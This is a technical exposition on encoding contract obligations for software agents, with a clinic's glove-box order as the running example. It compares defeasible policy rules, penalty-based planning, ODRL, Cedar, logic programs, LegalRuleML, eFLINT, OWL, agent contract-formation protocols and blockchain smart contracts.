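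Their 2006 system is not itself a defeasible logic, one whose rules can have exceptions. They report that it combines easily with one, and that the combination works very well for business contracts, where secondary duties are common.

### When a recall overrides the duty to deliver

Suppose a regulator recalls the boxes on day 8. The supplier should now keep them in its warehouse, and it shouldn't lose money for doing so. The recall is an exception because it removes the duty, whereas a supplier that is merely late has breached a duty that still applied.

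The policy language AOPL, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008, can express this. The version below follows Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*. The word `normally` marks a rule that can have exceptions, and `obl` stands for "obligatory":

```
d1: normally  obl(deliver)   if ordered
d2: normally ¬obl(deliver)   if recalled
prefer(d2, d1)
```

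Without the last line, a program would reason as follows:

1. The clinic has ordered and the regulator has recalled the boxes, so the conditions of both rules hold.
2. Rule d1 applies unless the program can establish that delivery is not obligatory.
3. Rule d2 applies unless the program can establish that delivery is obligatory.
4. Either rule can therefore apply and block the other. The program returns two answers, one with the duty to deliver and one without it.

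With the last line, there is only one answer:

1. The conditions of both rules hold, as before.
2. Rule d2 has priority and its condition holds, so d1 doesn't apply.
3. Nothing else makes delivery obligatory, so d2 applies.
4. The supplier has no duty to deliver.

If there is no recall, the condition of d2 is false, so the priority has no effect and d1 applies as usual.

Rule d2 only releases the supplier from its duty. To forbid delivery, the contract needs a rule such as `d3: normally obl(¬deliver) if recalled`. A developer could easily write d1 and d3 but forget to set the priority between them. In Tummala and Inclezan's translation, a rule blocks another only if one conclusion is the direct negation of the other. The negation of `obl(deliver)` is `¬obl(deliver)`, not `obl(¬deliver)`, so neither rule would block the other, and the program would return a single answer containing both a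 duty to deliver and a duty not to. Testing the rules by looking for multiple answers would miss the mistake.

The distinction between an exception and a breach affects the price. Suppose the supplier sends safe replacement boxes on day 20. If the recall was an exception, the supplier didn't breach the original deadline and the price is €900. If the program treats the recall as an ordinary delay, the supplier is ten days late and the price falls by the maximum 10%, to €810. The contract should set a new deadline for the replacements, because the three lines above don't contain one.

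### Three kinds of conflict

Some norms contradict each other as written. For example, the contract may require the supplier to print the order number on the parcel, while an annex forbids it. A program can find such conflicts before anyone places an order by checking each pair of norms for opposite duties whose conditions can hold at the same time. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a journal issue edited by Villata (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan treat these checks as one of the main verification problems for norms and warn that more expressive norms generally take more computation to check. The parties can resolve the conflict by correcting the text or agreeing that the main contract overrides its annexes.

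Governatori and Rotolo would not count this as a genuine conflict if either norm came with a compensation. If the annex said "no order number on the parcel, otherwise pay €5", the supplier could print the number, pay €5 and reach an acceptable state. The norms would then be consistent, but the supplier would lose €5 on every parcel, so a checking program should still report the clash.

Other norms conflict only in certain circumstances. Suppose the supplier owes the clinic 90 boxes and a hospital 60 boxes, both by day 10, and has 100 in its warehouse. Comparing the texts of the two contracts would not reveal the conflict, because their terms are compatible. To detect it, the program needs the stock figures and has to search for a plan that fulfils both duties and find that none exists. It should repeat the search when the facts change, since a shipment on day 6 could remove the conflict.

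Giving one duty priority can settle a conflict of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but must rush a choking child to hospital. The duty to the child clearly comes first. Neither of the supplier's two orders has such an obvious priority. The supplier can buy more boxes, ask one customer to accept a later date, or break one contract and provide the compensation.

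The hardest conflicts are between two domains with no authority above both. Suppose the supplier sells through an online marketplace that requires a report on every order, while the clinic's contract forbids passing on order data. Each set of rules is consistent by itself. To find the conflict, someone has to combine them and work out that the marketplace's "transaction report" contains the clinic's "order data". This may be impossible in advance if one side doesn't publish its rules.

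A program can represent this conflict without contradicting itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an operator that means "according to the normative system". With one such operator for each domain, the supplier can record that reporting is forbidden according to the clinic and obligatory according to the marketplace. This doesn't settle what to do, and a `prefer` line won't either, because neither domain has the authority to rank the other's rules. The supplier can ask the clinic, to which it owes confidentiality, for a waiver. It can also decline the order, or break one rule and face the legal consequences. The simplest solution is an exception in the contract for reports that a marketplace requires, but the parties have to think of it before the first order.

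Until someone resolves a conflict, the program still has to reason about the supplier's other duties. Standard deontic logic can't do this, since one conflict makes everything obligatory. Logicians have built conflict-tolerant logics by weakening the standard principles, for instance by no longer combining two duties into one, but this also blocks some harmless conclusions. If the supplier must send an invoice and must ensure that any invoice shows the order number, these logics no longer yield a duty to show the number, even when the conflict is about something else. Newer *adaptive* logics suspend a principle only for the duties in conflict, which keeps most of the useful conclusions.

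### Choosing between plans by their penalties

Tummala and Inclezan's framework, published in December 2025, helps an agent choose a plan when every available plan breaks some rule. Policy writers attach penalty points to each rule, and the points can depend on how serious the breach is. In their traffic example, the penalty is three points for exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph or more and two for driving past a stop sign. The program adds points whenever the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory, and an action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

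The agent then ranks its plans by total penalty and total time. In non-emergency mode it minimises the penalty first and uses time only to break ties. In emergency mode it does the reverse. On one route, the emergency agent takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, mainly for speeding, while the non-emergency agent takes 67 units and incurs none.

This ordering is dangerous in emergency mode because any time saved outweighs any number of points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore added a fixed constraint that excludes any plan that breaks the rules protecting pedestrians and stopped school buses. The people in charge of the agent can relax this constraint for cases where every option harms someone.

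Tummala and Inclezan compared the framework with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, in which agents willing to break rules simply looked for the plan with the fewest steps. They used 14 scenarios in a building with nine rooms and 13 in a small simulated town:

| Test | New framework | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | Under 0.5 seconds | 2.3 to 3.4 seconds |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios with six speeds | 3.6 to 5.5 seconds | 0.6 to 1.8 seconds |
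| Traffic, 3 scenarios with eleven speeds | 12.6 to 18.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.2 seconds |

The traffic plans took longer to compute because the new framework also searches for the best speed on every road. When Tummala and Inclezan made the program ignore rules about actions that were physically impossible at the time, the time for the slowest traffic scenario fell to about six seconds.

The plans were better in some important ways. In one emergency scenario, the earlier agent drove on while pedestrians were crossing, and the new one stopped for them. But on the way to the crossing, the new agent drove at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. It had no reason to prefer 65 mph, because the penalty and travel time would have been the same. The penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, and the time scale treats all speeds above 55 mph alike.

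The cap on the clinic's price cut has the same flaw, since a supplier that cares only about the price has no reason to deliver on day 16 rather than day 60.

These tests show that the method works on small problems with penalties its designers chose for illustration, but not how to choose good penalties for a real contract. The method also assumes unambiguous rules, so someone has to settle conflicts like the one between d1 and d2 before the agent starts planning.

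### Whether a priced breach is still a duty

Suppose the supplier's agent can send the boxes by courier for an extra €50, to arrive on day 10, or by ordinary post at no extra cost, to arrive on day 12. Late delivery would cost €36, so an agent that minimises cost will choose ordinary post and save €14. Critics of pricing can cite this as proof that the duty to deliver by day 10 has turned into a fee for slower delivery.

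Some theories of obligation invite the objection that breaching a duty and accepting the sanction is just another option. The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined an obligation, roughly, as something whose omission necessarily leads to a sanction. On this definition, an agent that accepts the sanction has little else to answer for. Classical logic doesn't distinguish a duty from its fallback either. It treats "deliver on time, or if not, reduce the price" as equivalent to "deliver on time or reduce the price", which offers two options of equal standing.

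Governatori and Rotolo reply that the order of the options matters. They accept that someone who faces the rule "do x or you will be sanctioned" has two options, and that even the second can be acceptable. But the norm requires the first, and a party that takes the second has still committed a violation. In their logic, A ⊗ B is therefore not the same as "A or B". The late supplier has committed a breach, unlike a customer who pays extra for express shipping.

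This is a good answer about what the contract means, but it won't change the behaviour of an agent that considers only the €36. Either the record has to have consequences for the agent, such as the clinic dropping suppliers after three late deliveries, or the agent's designer has to rank compliance above cost, as in the non-emergency mode, so that no saving justifies a breach.

The parties may be happy with a fee for late boxes. Alechina, Dastani and Logan consider it an advantage that sanctions leave agents free to break a norm, because this makes the agents' behaviour more flexible. A clinic with two weeks of stock loses little when a delivery arrives on day 12, and the €36 fee may well cover that loss.

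Confidentiality is different because a price cut can't make the order data secret again. The contract sets no penalty for passing the data on, and Tummala and Inclezan's framework adds no points for breaking a rule without a penalty, so an agent using it would treat selling the clinic's data as carrying no penalty. The supplier's developer should therefore enter the prohibition as a fixed constraint, like the one that protects pedestrians.

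## Choosing a language for the rules

The clinic's norms have so far appeared in Custard, in chains of duties joined by ⊗, and in AOPL. All three notations come from research groups, and the supplier's software probably reads none of them. The clinic therefore has to weigh what a language can express against who else uses it. Five questions narrow the choice:

- Can the language express duties, or can it only allow and refuse requests?
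- Does it handle deadlines and exceptions?
- Does it have a formal definition, so that two programs given the same rules and facts must reach the same result?
- Does every check finish?
- Who can read it?

Two clauses from the clinic's contract make a good test. One forbids the supplier from passing on the order data, and the other requires payment within five days of acceptance.

### The data clause in three languages

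The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a W3C standard for writing terms of use. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a policy is a group of rules, and each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. The party that issues a rule is the assigner, and the party that receives it is the assignee. Either can be a software agent. Without its `@context` line, the clinic's clause could look like this:

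```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "urn:example:policy:order-data",
  "profile": "urn:example:odrl-profile",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [{
    "assigner": "did:example:clinic",
    "assignee": "did:example:supplier",
    "target": "urn:example:order-data",
    "action": "use"
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "assigner": "did:example:clinic",
    "assignee": "did:example:supplier",
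    "target": "urn:example:order-data",
    "action": ["distribute", "grantUse"]
  }]
}
```

The action names come from W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018). The prohibition lists two actions because the supplier could let a data broker search the orders on the supplier's own server without sending a copy, which would be granting use but arguably not distributing. The permission is included because some programs would otherwise forbid the supplier even to read the order. Distributing is a kind of use, so the permission and the prohibition overlap, and the `conflict` line gives the prohibition priority. By default, ODRL treats such an overlap as an error.

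Cedar is an authorisation language that Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023. An application asks whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource, and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny":

```
forbid (
  principal in Organisation::"supplier",
  action == Action::"passOn",
  resource in Dataset::"order-data"
);
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, whatever their order in the file. Its developers proved this with Lean, a proof checker. The language has no loops, so every decision finishes, and a lawyer could probably read the rule above without training. But Cedar can block an action only if the supplier's software checks with it first. An employee could email the order data to a friend without that check, and Cedar cannot record that the supplier has broken a promise to the clinic.

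Cedar also skips any rule that causes an error. If the `forbid` rule tested a field called `orderedBy` and an old record lacked it, Cedar would ignore the prohibition for that record, and a broader `permit` could then let the data out. Developers can catch most such errors in advance by running Cedar's validator on the rules.

A logic program can examine what has already happened:

```
violated(orderData, Order, Day) :-
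    passedOn(supplier, Recipient, Order, Day),
    not exempt(Recipient).

exempt(marketplace).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The supplier violates the clause on any day when it passes the data to a recipient that isn't exempt. The second rule adds the previous section's exception for marketplace reports. In Cedar, the exception would have to go in an `unless` clause of the `forbid` rule, because no `permit` can override a `forbid`. In ODRL, it could be a constraint on the prohibition's recipient. Setting `conflict` to favour permissions would be a mistake, since the general permission to use the data would then cancel the whole prohibition.

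The logic program has no built-in concept of a prohibition. Its author chose the word `violated`, and another company's program might use `breach` for the same thing. ODRL's main advantage over the logic program is a shared vocabulary.

### Adding the payment deadline

The logic program needs two more rules:

```
inTime(Order) :-
    accepted(Order, A), paid(Order, P), P <= A + 5.

violated(payment, Order, A + 6) :-
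    accepted(Order, A), today(D), D > A + 5,
    not inTime(Order).
```

In the worked case, the clinic accepted the boxes on day 13 and paid on day 19. The first rule fails because 19 is more than 18, so the second rule reports a violation on day 19, the same date that Custard gave. The program still needs a log and today's date from outside, but it does the rest itself.

Cedar can't express the duty to pay. A developer might try to approximate it with a rule that permits the agent to pay only within five days of acceptance. On day 19 the clinic's system would then refuse to make the late payment, and the supplier would be worse off than with no rule. Cedar can determine whether the agent may pay, but detecting that it hasn't paid requires another program.

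ODRL can express the duty, in a second agreement with the roles swapped so that the clinic is the assignee. Suppose the clinic placed the order on 1 February 2027, which makes 19 February the last day to pay:

```
"obligation": [{
  "assigner": "did:example:supplier",
  "assignee": "did:example:clinic",
  "action": [{
    "rdf:value": { "@id": "odrl:compensate" },
    "refinement": [
      { "leftOperand": "payAmount", "operator": "eq",
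        "rightOperand": { "@value": "864.00",
                          "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
        "unit": "urn:example:euro" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "2027-02-20",
                          "@type": "xsd:date" } }
    ]
  }]
}]
```

Nobody could have written this file when the parties signed the contract, because the date depends on when the clinic accepts the boxes and the amount depends on when they arrive. Another program has to fill in both. ODRL has terms for events and lengths of time, and a connective, `andSequence`, for requiring constraints to be satisfied in order. But the two most complete attempts to formalise ODRL 2.2 leave it out because its meaning is unclear.

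| | Data clause | Payment deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ODRL | Yes | Yes, once another program supplies the date and amount |
| Cedar | Yes, for requests that reach it | No |
| Logic program | Yes, after the event | Yes, given a log and the date |

### What ODRL means by a duty

ODRL uses one class, `Duty`, for four different things. *ODRL Formal Semantics*, an unfinished W3C draft, distinguishes them. An *obligation* stands alone, like the clinic's duty to pay. A *condition* is something a party must do before using a permission, such as paying €5 before playing a song. A *consequence* follows an unfulfilled duty, as the price cut follows late delivery. A *remedy* follows the breach of a prohibition. The clinic's contract has no remedy for a leak of the order data, but the parties could add one requiring the supplier to pay €500.

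*Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025) defines a remedy as a duty that, once fulfilled, restores the prohibition to "not infringed". A supplier that leaked the data on day 20 and paid on day 30 would be non-compliant from day 20 to day 29 and compliant afterwards. Governatori and Rotolo would still count the leak as a violation, which suits confidentiality better.

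The definition is also weak because it requires only that the remedy come after the breach, so one payment can cover any number of earlier leaks. If a general permission covers the act, as it does in the clinic's policy, a supplier that passed the data on ten times and then paid €500 once would be fully compliant. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition with the same weakness under the same condition. Until ODRL can tie each remedy to a particular breach, the clinic's own software will have to count the leaks and the payments.

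### How two programs can disagree about one policy

W3C's finished ODRL documents define the rules in ordinary prose, so programmers have to settle unclear points themselves. Nobody seems to have published a test in which two existing tools gave different results, but attempts to formalise ODRL conflict with each other, and programs that followed them would too.

In an example from W3C's draft, Billie may play a song but has a duty to pay €5, and the duty has the constraint "Sunday". Billie plays the song on a Tuesday without paying. Under the draft, the duty is inactive on Tuesdays, so the action is permitted. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definition, a duty can't be fulfilled while its constraint is false, so the action isn't permitted. They say ODRL's text supports their reading but acknowledge that some of its examples seem to support the other.

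The clinic's payment deadline could have the same problem. The listing above puts the date in a *refinement*, which describes the required act. A developer might just as naturally put it in a *constraint*, which belongs to the rule as a whole. On one reading, a clinic that hadn't paid by 19 February would be in breach, while on the other, the duty would become inactive on 20 February and the clinic would owe nothing.

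Programs can also produce different results for actions that a policy doesn't mention. W3C (2016) stated in an early draft that any use not explicitly permitted was prohibited, but ODRL 2.2 has no such default. If the clinic's policy contained only the prohibition, a program that forbids whatever isn't permitted would report a violation when the supplier's warehouse opened the order to pack the boxes. A program with the opposite default would report a violation only if someone passed the data on. If the policy also permits use of the data, as in the first listing, neither program would report a violation when the warehouse opens the order.

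Salas and colleagues and Bonatti and colleagues both assume that everything not permitted is forbidden, and they apply this to every action in the log. The supplier would then violate the data policy by delivering the boxes, because the policy contains no permission to deliver anything. ODRL has no way to state which actions a policy governs, so whoever runs the check should first remove the log entries unrelated to the order data.

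ODRL can also leave it unclear how many parties must act. If two clinics ordered jointly and the duty to pay named both, Salas and colleagues would accept a payment by either clinic, while Bonatti and colleagues would require a joint payment. The duty could also mean that each clinic must pay separately, and ODRL provides no way to specify which reading is intended.

### Work on a formal definition in 2025 and 2026

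Salas and colleagues turn each policy into a database query. An event is a row with a time, an action, an actor, an asset and any other relevant details. A rule is a list of conditions, and it matches an event if the event meets all of them. In the basic version, a log violates a policy if at least one of these is true:

- some event matches no permission
- some event matches a prohibition
- some obligation matches no event

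They add duties, remedies and consequences by comparing the times of events. They also define when one policy is stricter than another. If every log that satisfies the supplier's proposed policy also satisfies the clinic's, the clinic can accept the proposal. For basic policies in a suitable form, a program can check this rule by rule, looking for a permission the clinic doesn't grant or an obligation the supplier hasn't accepted. The UPCAST project uses their implementation to help parties negotiate in data marketplaces.

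Bonatti and colleagues define which records comply without saying how a program should check, so different tools can use the definition as a common reference. They prove that if an access-control program and an auditing program are both correct by that definition, the auditing program will never overturn the other's decision to allow an action. Their definition covers only part of ODRL and leaves out, for example, limits on how many times a party may do something.

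*Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026) compares policies whose constraints could refer to more than one dimension, such as a size limit that doesn't specify width or height. If its method reports a conflict between two policies, no request can satisfy both. In *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation*, Salas and Pareti (2026) convert policies to a standard form before comparing them.

W3C's own work has moved more slowly. Fornara (2025) told the ODRL mailing list in November that the semantics group was still discussing permissions. The draft now includes worked examples for permissions and prohibitions, but its section on the evaluator's output contains only the words "Pending to be written". The draft makes the default for unmentioned actions an optional evaluator setting. Two companies could still choose different settings for the same file, so Bonatti and colleagues' proposal to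 put the default in the policy seems better.

In July 2026, W3C held a workshop in London on ODRL's future, which it intended to lead to a proposal for a new working group. *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth), written for the workshop, lists seven problems, including most of those above. Another is that ODRL treats a permission's duty as something to do beforehand, so it can't express "you may collect personal data but must delete them within one month". *A Future Path for ODRL* (Iannella, 2026) suggests that the group run from January 2027 to December 2028 and produce a third version with a model of how to evaluate policies. A clinic that needs ODRL before then will have to agree with its suppliers on what the unclear points mean.

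### LegalRuleML and eFLINT

LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, is an XML format for legal rules. It can link each rule to the passage of law it came from, record competing interpretations, and specify when a rule was in force. It also has elements for one rule overriding another and for an ordered list of duties, similar to ⊗. The clinic could use it to send a supplier a formal version of a procurement law, with references a lawyer could check.

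A LegalRuleML file needs a separate reasoner to translate its rules into a logic, often a defeasible one, and apply them to the facts. OASIS left the choice of logic open, so the parties have to agree on a reasoner as well as a file. The best-known large example of LegalRuleML is probably the DAPRECO knowledge base, which represents provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, using a form of input/output logic. The XML is verbose, and most lawyers would need an editor that hides it.

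eFLINT, which researchers in Amsterdam introduced in 2020, can run rules directly. It follows Hohfeld's pairs of legal positions, so every duty has a holder and a claimant. The payment norm would look roughly like this, leaving out the declarations of facts:

```
Duty pay-for-order
  Holder clinic
  Claimant supplier
  Related to order
  Violated when payment-late(order)

Act accept-boxes
  Actor clinic
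  Recipient supplier
  Related to order
  Conditioned by delivered(order)
  Creates pay-for-order(clinic, supplier, order)
```

A user can enter an action in eFLINT and see which duties it creates or ends. If the clinic tries to accept the boxes before delivery, eFLINT reports that the act wasn't allowed. Users can therefore test a set of rules on invented cases before anyone relies on the rules. eFLINT has no clock, so another program must report that the payment is late. Its developers have used it for parts of the GDPR and for agreements on sharing medical data.

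### Ontologies and checks that always finish

An ontology describes the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. Ontologies on the web are usually written in W3C's OWL. Francesconi's *Reasoning with Deontic Notions in a Decidable Framework* uses OWL to check compliance by describing the things that comply. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the ontology has a class of vehicles with a speed, and it defines a compliant vehicle as one whose speed is between 0 and 90 km/h. A reasoner then sorts the recorded vehicles into classes.

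A question is decidable if some program can always answer it correctly in a finite time. Full OWL doesn't guarantee this, so Francesconi uses only subsets that do. To stay within them, he leaves out exceptions, conflicts between norms and contradictory information. Even a decidable check can be too slow in practice, so OWL 2 also has smaller subsets for very large collections of data.

The payment deadline is awkward to express in OWL. OWL could define punctual payments as those made at most five days after acceptance, but another program would normally have to count the days. OWL also assumes that its data may be incomplete, so if the log contains no payment, the reasoner can't conclude that none was made. The logic program's `not` treats a missing payment as no payment, which is what the supplier needs if the log is complete.

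OWL is better suited to searching legal texts. Francesconi's example is a rule that suppliers must tell consumers the contract terms. An editor labels the rule as a duty of the supplier, and the reasoner infers that it is also a right of the consumer, so a search for consumers' rights will find it. An earlier system, HARNESS, used OWL to classify legal cases as allowed or disallowed.

The other languages also need care if every check is to finish. Adding the facts and rules below to a logic program would make many solvers run until they exhausted the memory, because each day produces another:

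```
day(0).
day(D + 1) :- day(D).
```

Adding a final day to the second rule fixes this. The kind of question matters too. Salas and colleagues' queries always finish on a finite log, because a program can check the events one by one. Comparing two policies means reasoning about every possible log, and no program can always do that for database queries of this general type. Salas and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting their rule-by-rule method to the basic policies.

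### Matching needs to languages

| Need | Language | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Send terms of use to another organisation | ODRL | Agreement on the unclear points, and dates that depend on events |
| Allow or refuse a request before anything happens | Cedar | Duties, and actions that bypass the application |
| Find missed deadlines, with exceptions | Logic program | A complete log and a shared vocabulary |
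| Exchange formal versions of laws with their sources | LegalRuleML | A reasoner |
| Test how actions create and end duties | eFLINT | The passing of time |
| Search or classify a large body of legal data | A decidable subset of OWL 2 | Exceptions, and conclusions from missing facts |

A logic program would be enough to find breaches of the clinic's two clauses, and Custard would do the same with less code. If the supplier also wants to stop its own staff or agents from passing the data on, it needs something like Cedar as well. Languages built for whole contracts are worth considering once the parties also need rules for changing or ending the agreement.

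### The cost of combining two

Iannella would like organisations to exchange ODRL policies and translate them into whatever they use internally, with Cedar as one of the targets. Translation is the first difficulty, because Cedar can express the data clause as a `forbid` rule but has no equivalent for the payment duty. If the translator drops the duty silently, the supplier gets a set of rules that looks complete. The translator should list everything it couldn't convert, and someone has to give those rules to a program that reads the log.

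ODRL does not assign anyone to carry out a duty such as removing names before sharing data. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured what happens when no program carries it out either. When they only described the duty in a language model's instructions, protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases. When they turned it into a check on the agent's tool calls, no protected fields reached the model in 105 cases. The check covered only the fields it had been given, and values outside those fields still got through in all seven tests.

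Both languages also depend on definitions kept elsewhere. Lee and Lee made 90 changes to a data-sharing agreement and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six of the changes only reclassified a field, without changing the policy's text. All six altered what the policy allowed, but a tool that looked for changes in the text flagged none of them. In the clinic's case, if someone moved the delivery address from "order data" to "logistics data", the prohibition would no longer cover it, even though neither the ODRL file nor the Cedar file had changed. Changes to these definitions therefore need the same approval as changes to the rules.

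Finally, somebody has to check that the tools agree. Bonatti and colleagues point out that one proof of correctness per tool is enough if the tools share a formal definition. Otherwise each pair of tools needs its own proof, so ten tools would need 45 proofs instead of ten. Few companies will write such proofs, but the clinic and the supplier can agree on a set of test cases and run them through both systems after every change. The warehouse reading the order, a report to the marketplace and a payment on day 19 would be good first cases.

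## Building a contract out of norms

Even if the clinic and the supplier have written every norm for the order correctly, the supplier's copy could be an earlier draft with delivery by day 14, and the norms wouldn't determine which copy counts. If a road closure then delays the boxes, the norms also don't determine who may change the delivery date or what happens to the other duties when it changes. A contract therefore also needs rules for identifying the agreed copy and for changing its terms.

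Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, propose a model that keeps four kinds of record:

- A *relationship* has a permanent identifier and lists the participants and their goal.
- A *version* is a numbered text that nobody can edit later. It fixes which organisation has which role.
- A *commitment* is a single obligation with its own identifier. Besides the usual parts of a norm, it states the evidence required and the remedy.
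- An *evidence event* refers to the relationship, version and commitment that it supports.

With these records, a contract can add five things to a list of norms:

| Addition | In the clinic's contract |
|---|---|
| Parties | The clinic and the supplier, which stay bound if either replaces its agent |
| Consent to exact content | Both confirm the same text |
| Versions | Version 1 requires delivery by day 10 and still applies to whatever happened under it |
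| Powers to amend and terminate | The two parties together can adopt version 2 |
| Rules for what survives | The supplier must keep the order data confidential even after the clinic has paid |

In this model, the parties can record a relationship as properly closed only when every commitment has reached a permitted final state. The ban on passing on the order data, in the last row, has no end date, so the parties could never record the order as properly closed.

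### From proposal to activation

Wang and colleagues divide the formation of a contract into six steps. For the clinic's order, they could go like this:

1. The clinic's agent opens a provisional relationship and asks the supplier for 90 boxes by day 10.
2. The supplier's agent joins. It could also have declined or asked a question.
3. The supplier's agent offers the boxes at €10.50 each. The clinic's agent proposes €10, and the supplier's agent replies "accept".
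4. Software assembles a complete draft, including the terms on acceptance, payment, late delivery and order data. It checks that the terms fit together and that both sides have the authority to agree to them.
5. The software computes a hash of the relationship's identifier, the version number, the parties' roles and all the terms. The clinic's own system and the supplier's own system each confirm that hash.
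6. The software repeats its checks, stores the draft as version 1 and registers every commitment, all in one indivisible step.

The clinic's commitment to pay exists from step 6, although payment falls due only after the clinic accepts the boxes.

The "accept" in step 3 settles the price but creates no duty, because the agents haven't yet discussed when the clinic must pay. In a longer exchange, "accept" might also refer to an offer that the other side had already replaced, or come from an agent without the authority to commit its organisation. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a confirmation from a judgment ("day 10 looks feasible"), a conditional offer ("we can deliver sooner if you pay for freight") and a pending reply. Silence never counts as confirmation. If the supplier moves the delivery date to day 11 after the clinic has confirmed, the hash changes and the clinic has to confirm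 again.

These rules are for software, but a court might decide that the messages alone made a contract. Kadaboina (2026) notes in *Anumati* that under a US uniform law, a contract formed by electronic agents binds the person behind the agent, even if that person is unaware of it. The clinic and the supplier should therefore agree in writing, before their agents start negotiating, that only matching confirmations bind them.

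Wang and colleagues gave a language model 300 simulated cases, some of which had no possible valid contract. The model reached the right outcome in 196. Adding checks stopped 94 invalid contracts but didn't increase the number of right outcomes, because rejecting a bad draft neither repairs it nor shows that a valid one is impossible. Allowing one repair raised the number to 227, and several rounds of negotiation raised it to 238.

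Agents also struggle to collect matching confirmations. In an experiment with 477 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues compared two implementations of their rules. Agents using the first tried to activate a contract in 294 cases and succeeded in 19, while agents using the second tried in 467 and succeeded in 77. In both, the most common reason for rejection was a missing confirmation. The first implementation ended with 53 correct outcomes and the second with 54, and about half of these were correct decisions to walk away.

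### Smart contracts and violable contracts

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can change past entries. A *smart contract* is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out agreed steps when their conditions are met.

Singh and Chopra (2020) argue in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications* that this is the wrong model for most business agreements. Their main example is the DAO, a venture fund that consisted of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Attackers exploited a flaw in the program and took about $50 million. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2021) point out in *Hercule* that the program itself defined what the agreement meant, so there was no separate text to appeal to. A large share of Ethereum's users then agreed to resume from an earlier point in the record. This undid the theft but also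 discarded legitimate transactions and undermined the claim that nobody could change the record.

Singh and Chopra also object that smart contracts leave no room for a justified breach. Suppose a hospital forbids a nurse to share a patient's data without consent, but the patient is unconscious and a cardiologist needs the data. A program that enforced the rule would stop the nurse, but a hospital could review the case afterwards and even reward the nurse. Other terms concern events that no blockchain can control. In another of their examples, a holiday flat's contract forbids extra adults from staying overnight, but if the parents are taken to hospital, they may sensibly hire a babysitter anyway.

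One proposed form of contract is the *compact*, a set of norms written in a language based on Custard. The parties record events on a shared ledger, and a program computes each norm's state but doesn't act on it. Either party can break the compact, and the other can then prove the breach from the record.

A breach can also trigger a further norm. In Singh and Chopra's example, a marketplace promises the buyer a refund within two days if the seller fails to ship. The marketplace can break that promise too. It may belong to a larger organisation, and Singh and Chopra expect this nesting of organisations to end either at a self-contained organisation, as in Bitcoin, or at a real society.

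A *Ricardian contract* links a document in ordinary language to a program. Singh and Chopra object that this creates two standards of correctness, one that people read and one that computers apply. The parties could agree that the document prevails, so this objection seems weaker than their others. A compact has only one text, but people can misread that too. In the clinic's Custard listing, for example, `Ordered + 11` means "by day 10".

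### How Hercule computes a breach

Christie and colleagues built Hercule on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for groups with controlled membership. Each contract has one history, a JSON document to which the software adds events without ever changing old ones. On day 13, the history of the clinic's order could look like this:

```
{
  "_id": "order-4071",
  "Ordered":   { "$by": "clinic",   "boxes": 90, "$time": 0 },
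  "Delivered": { "$by": "supplier", "$time": 12 },
  "Accepted":  { "$by": "clinic",   "$time": 13 }
}
```

The payment norm would be roughly:

```
commitment Payment(clinic->supplier):
  created:    clinic.Ordered{boxes}
  detached:   clinic.Accepted @ t
  discharged: clinic.Paid{amount} @ [t, t+5]
```

Hercule turns each state of the norm into a query that examines one history at a time. Only a party that wants the answer has to run the query, while a typical smart contract makes every computer in the network repeat the work. The queries never write to the history, so a violation has no automatic consequence.

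The design is fast enough to keep up with Fabric, for which Christie and colleagues cite a maximum of around 400 transactions a second. They generated 200,000 random histories and ran the queries on a laptop, which processed between 3,000 and 6,000 changes a second.

Hercule would still cause two problems for the clinic. After the first query, the database may re-examine only histories that have changed. A missed deadline adds nothing to the history, so a query on day 11 could repeat the answer from day 10 and miss the late delivery. Adding a dated entry to every open history each day would fix this. The second problem is the clinic's monthly spending limit, which depends on several orders. Hercule can't combine separate histories, so the clinic would have to keep all of a month's orders in one history.

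### Where automatic execution works better

Singh and Chopra accept that smart contracts can work when everything they deal with exists on the blockchain, as bitcoins do. The clinic's payment nearly meets this condition. Suppose the clinic deposits €900 with a smart contract when it places the order. The storeroom's scanner reports the delivery on day 12, and the clinic accepts the boxes on day 13. The smart contract immediately sends €864 to the supplier and returns €36 to the clinic, so the clinic can't pay late. This is an advantage over a compact, because proof of a breach is worth little to a supplier if suing a foreign customer would cost more than €900.

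In return, the clinic loses the use of its money for 13 days. The program also depends on whoever reports the delivery. If the driver left the boxes at the gate on day 10, the supplier could claim the full price, but the program would already have returned the €36. A deposit also cannot stop the supplier's staff from passing on the order data.

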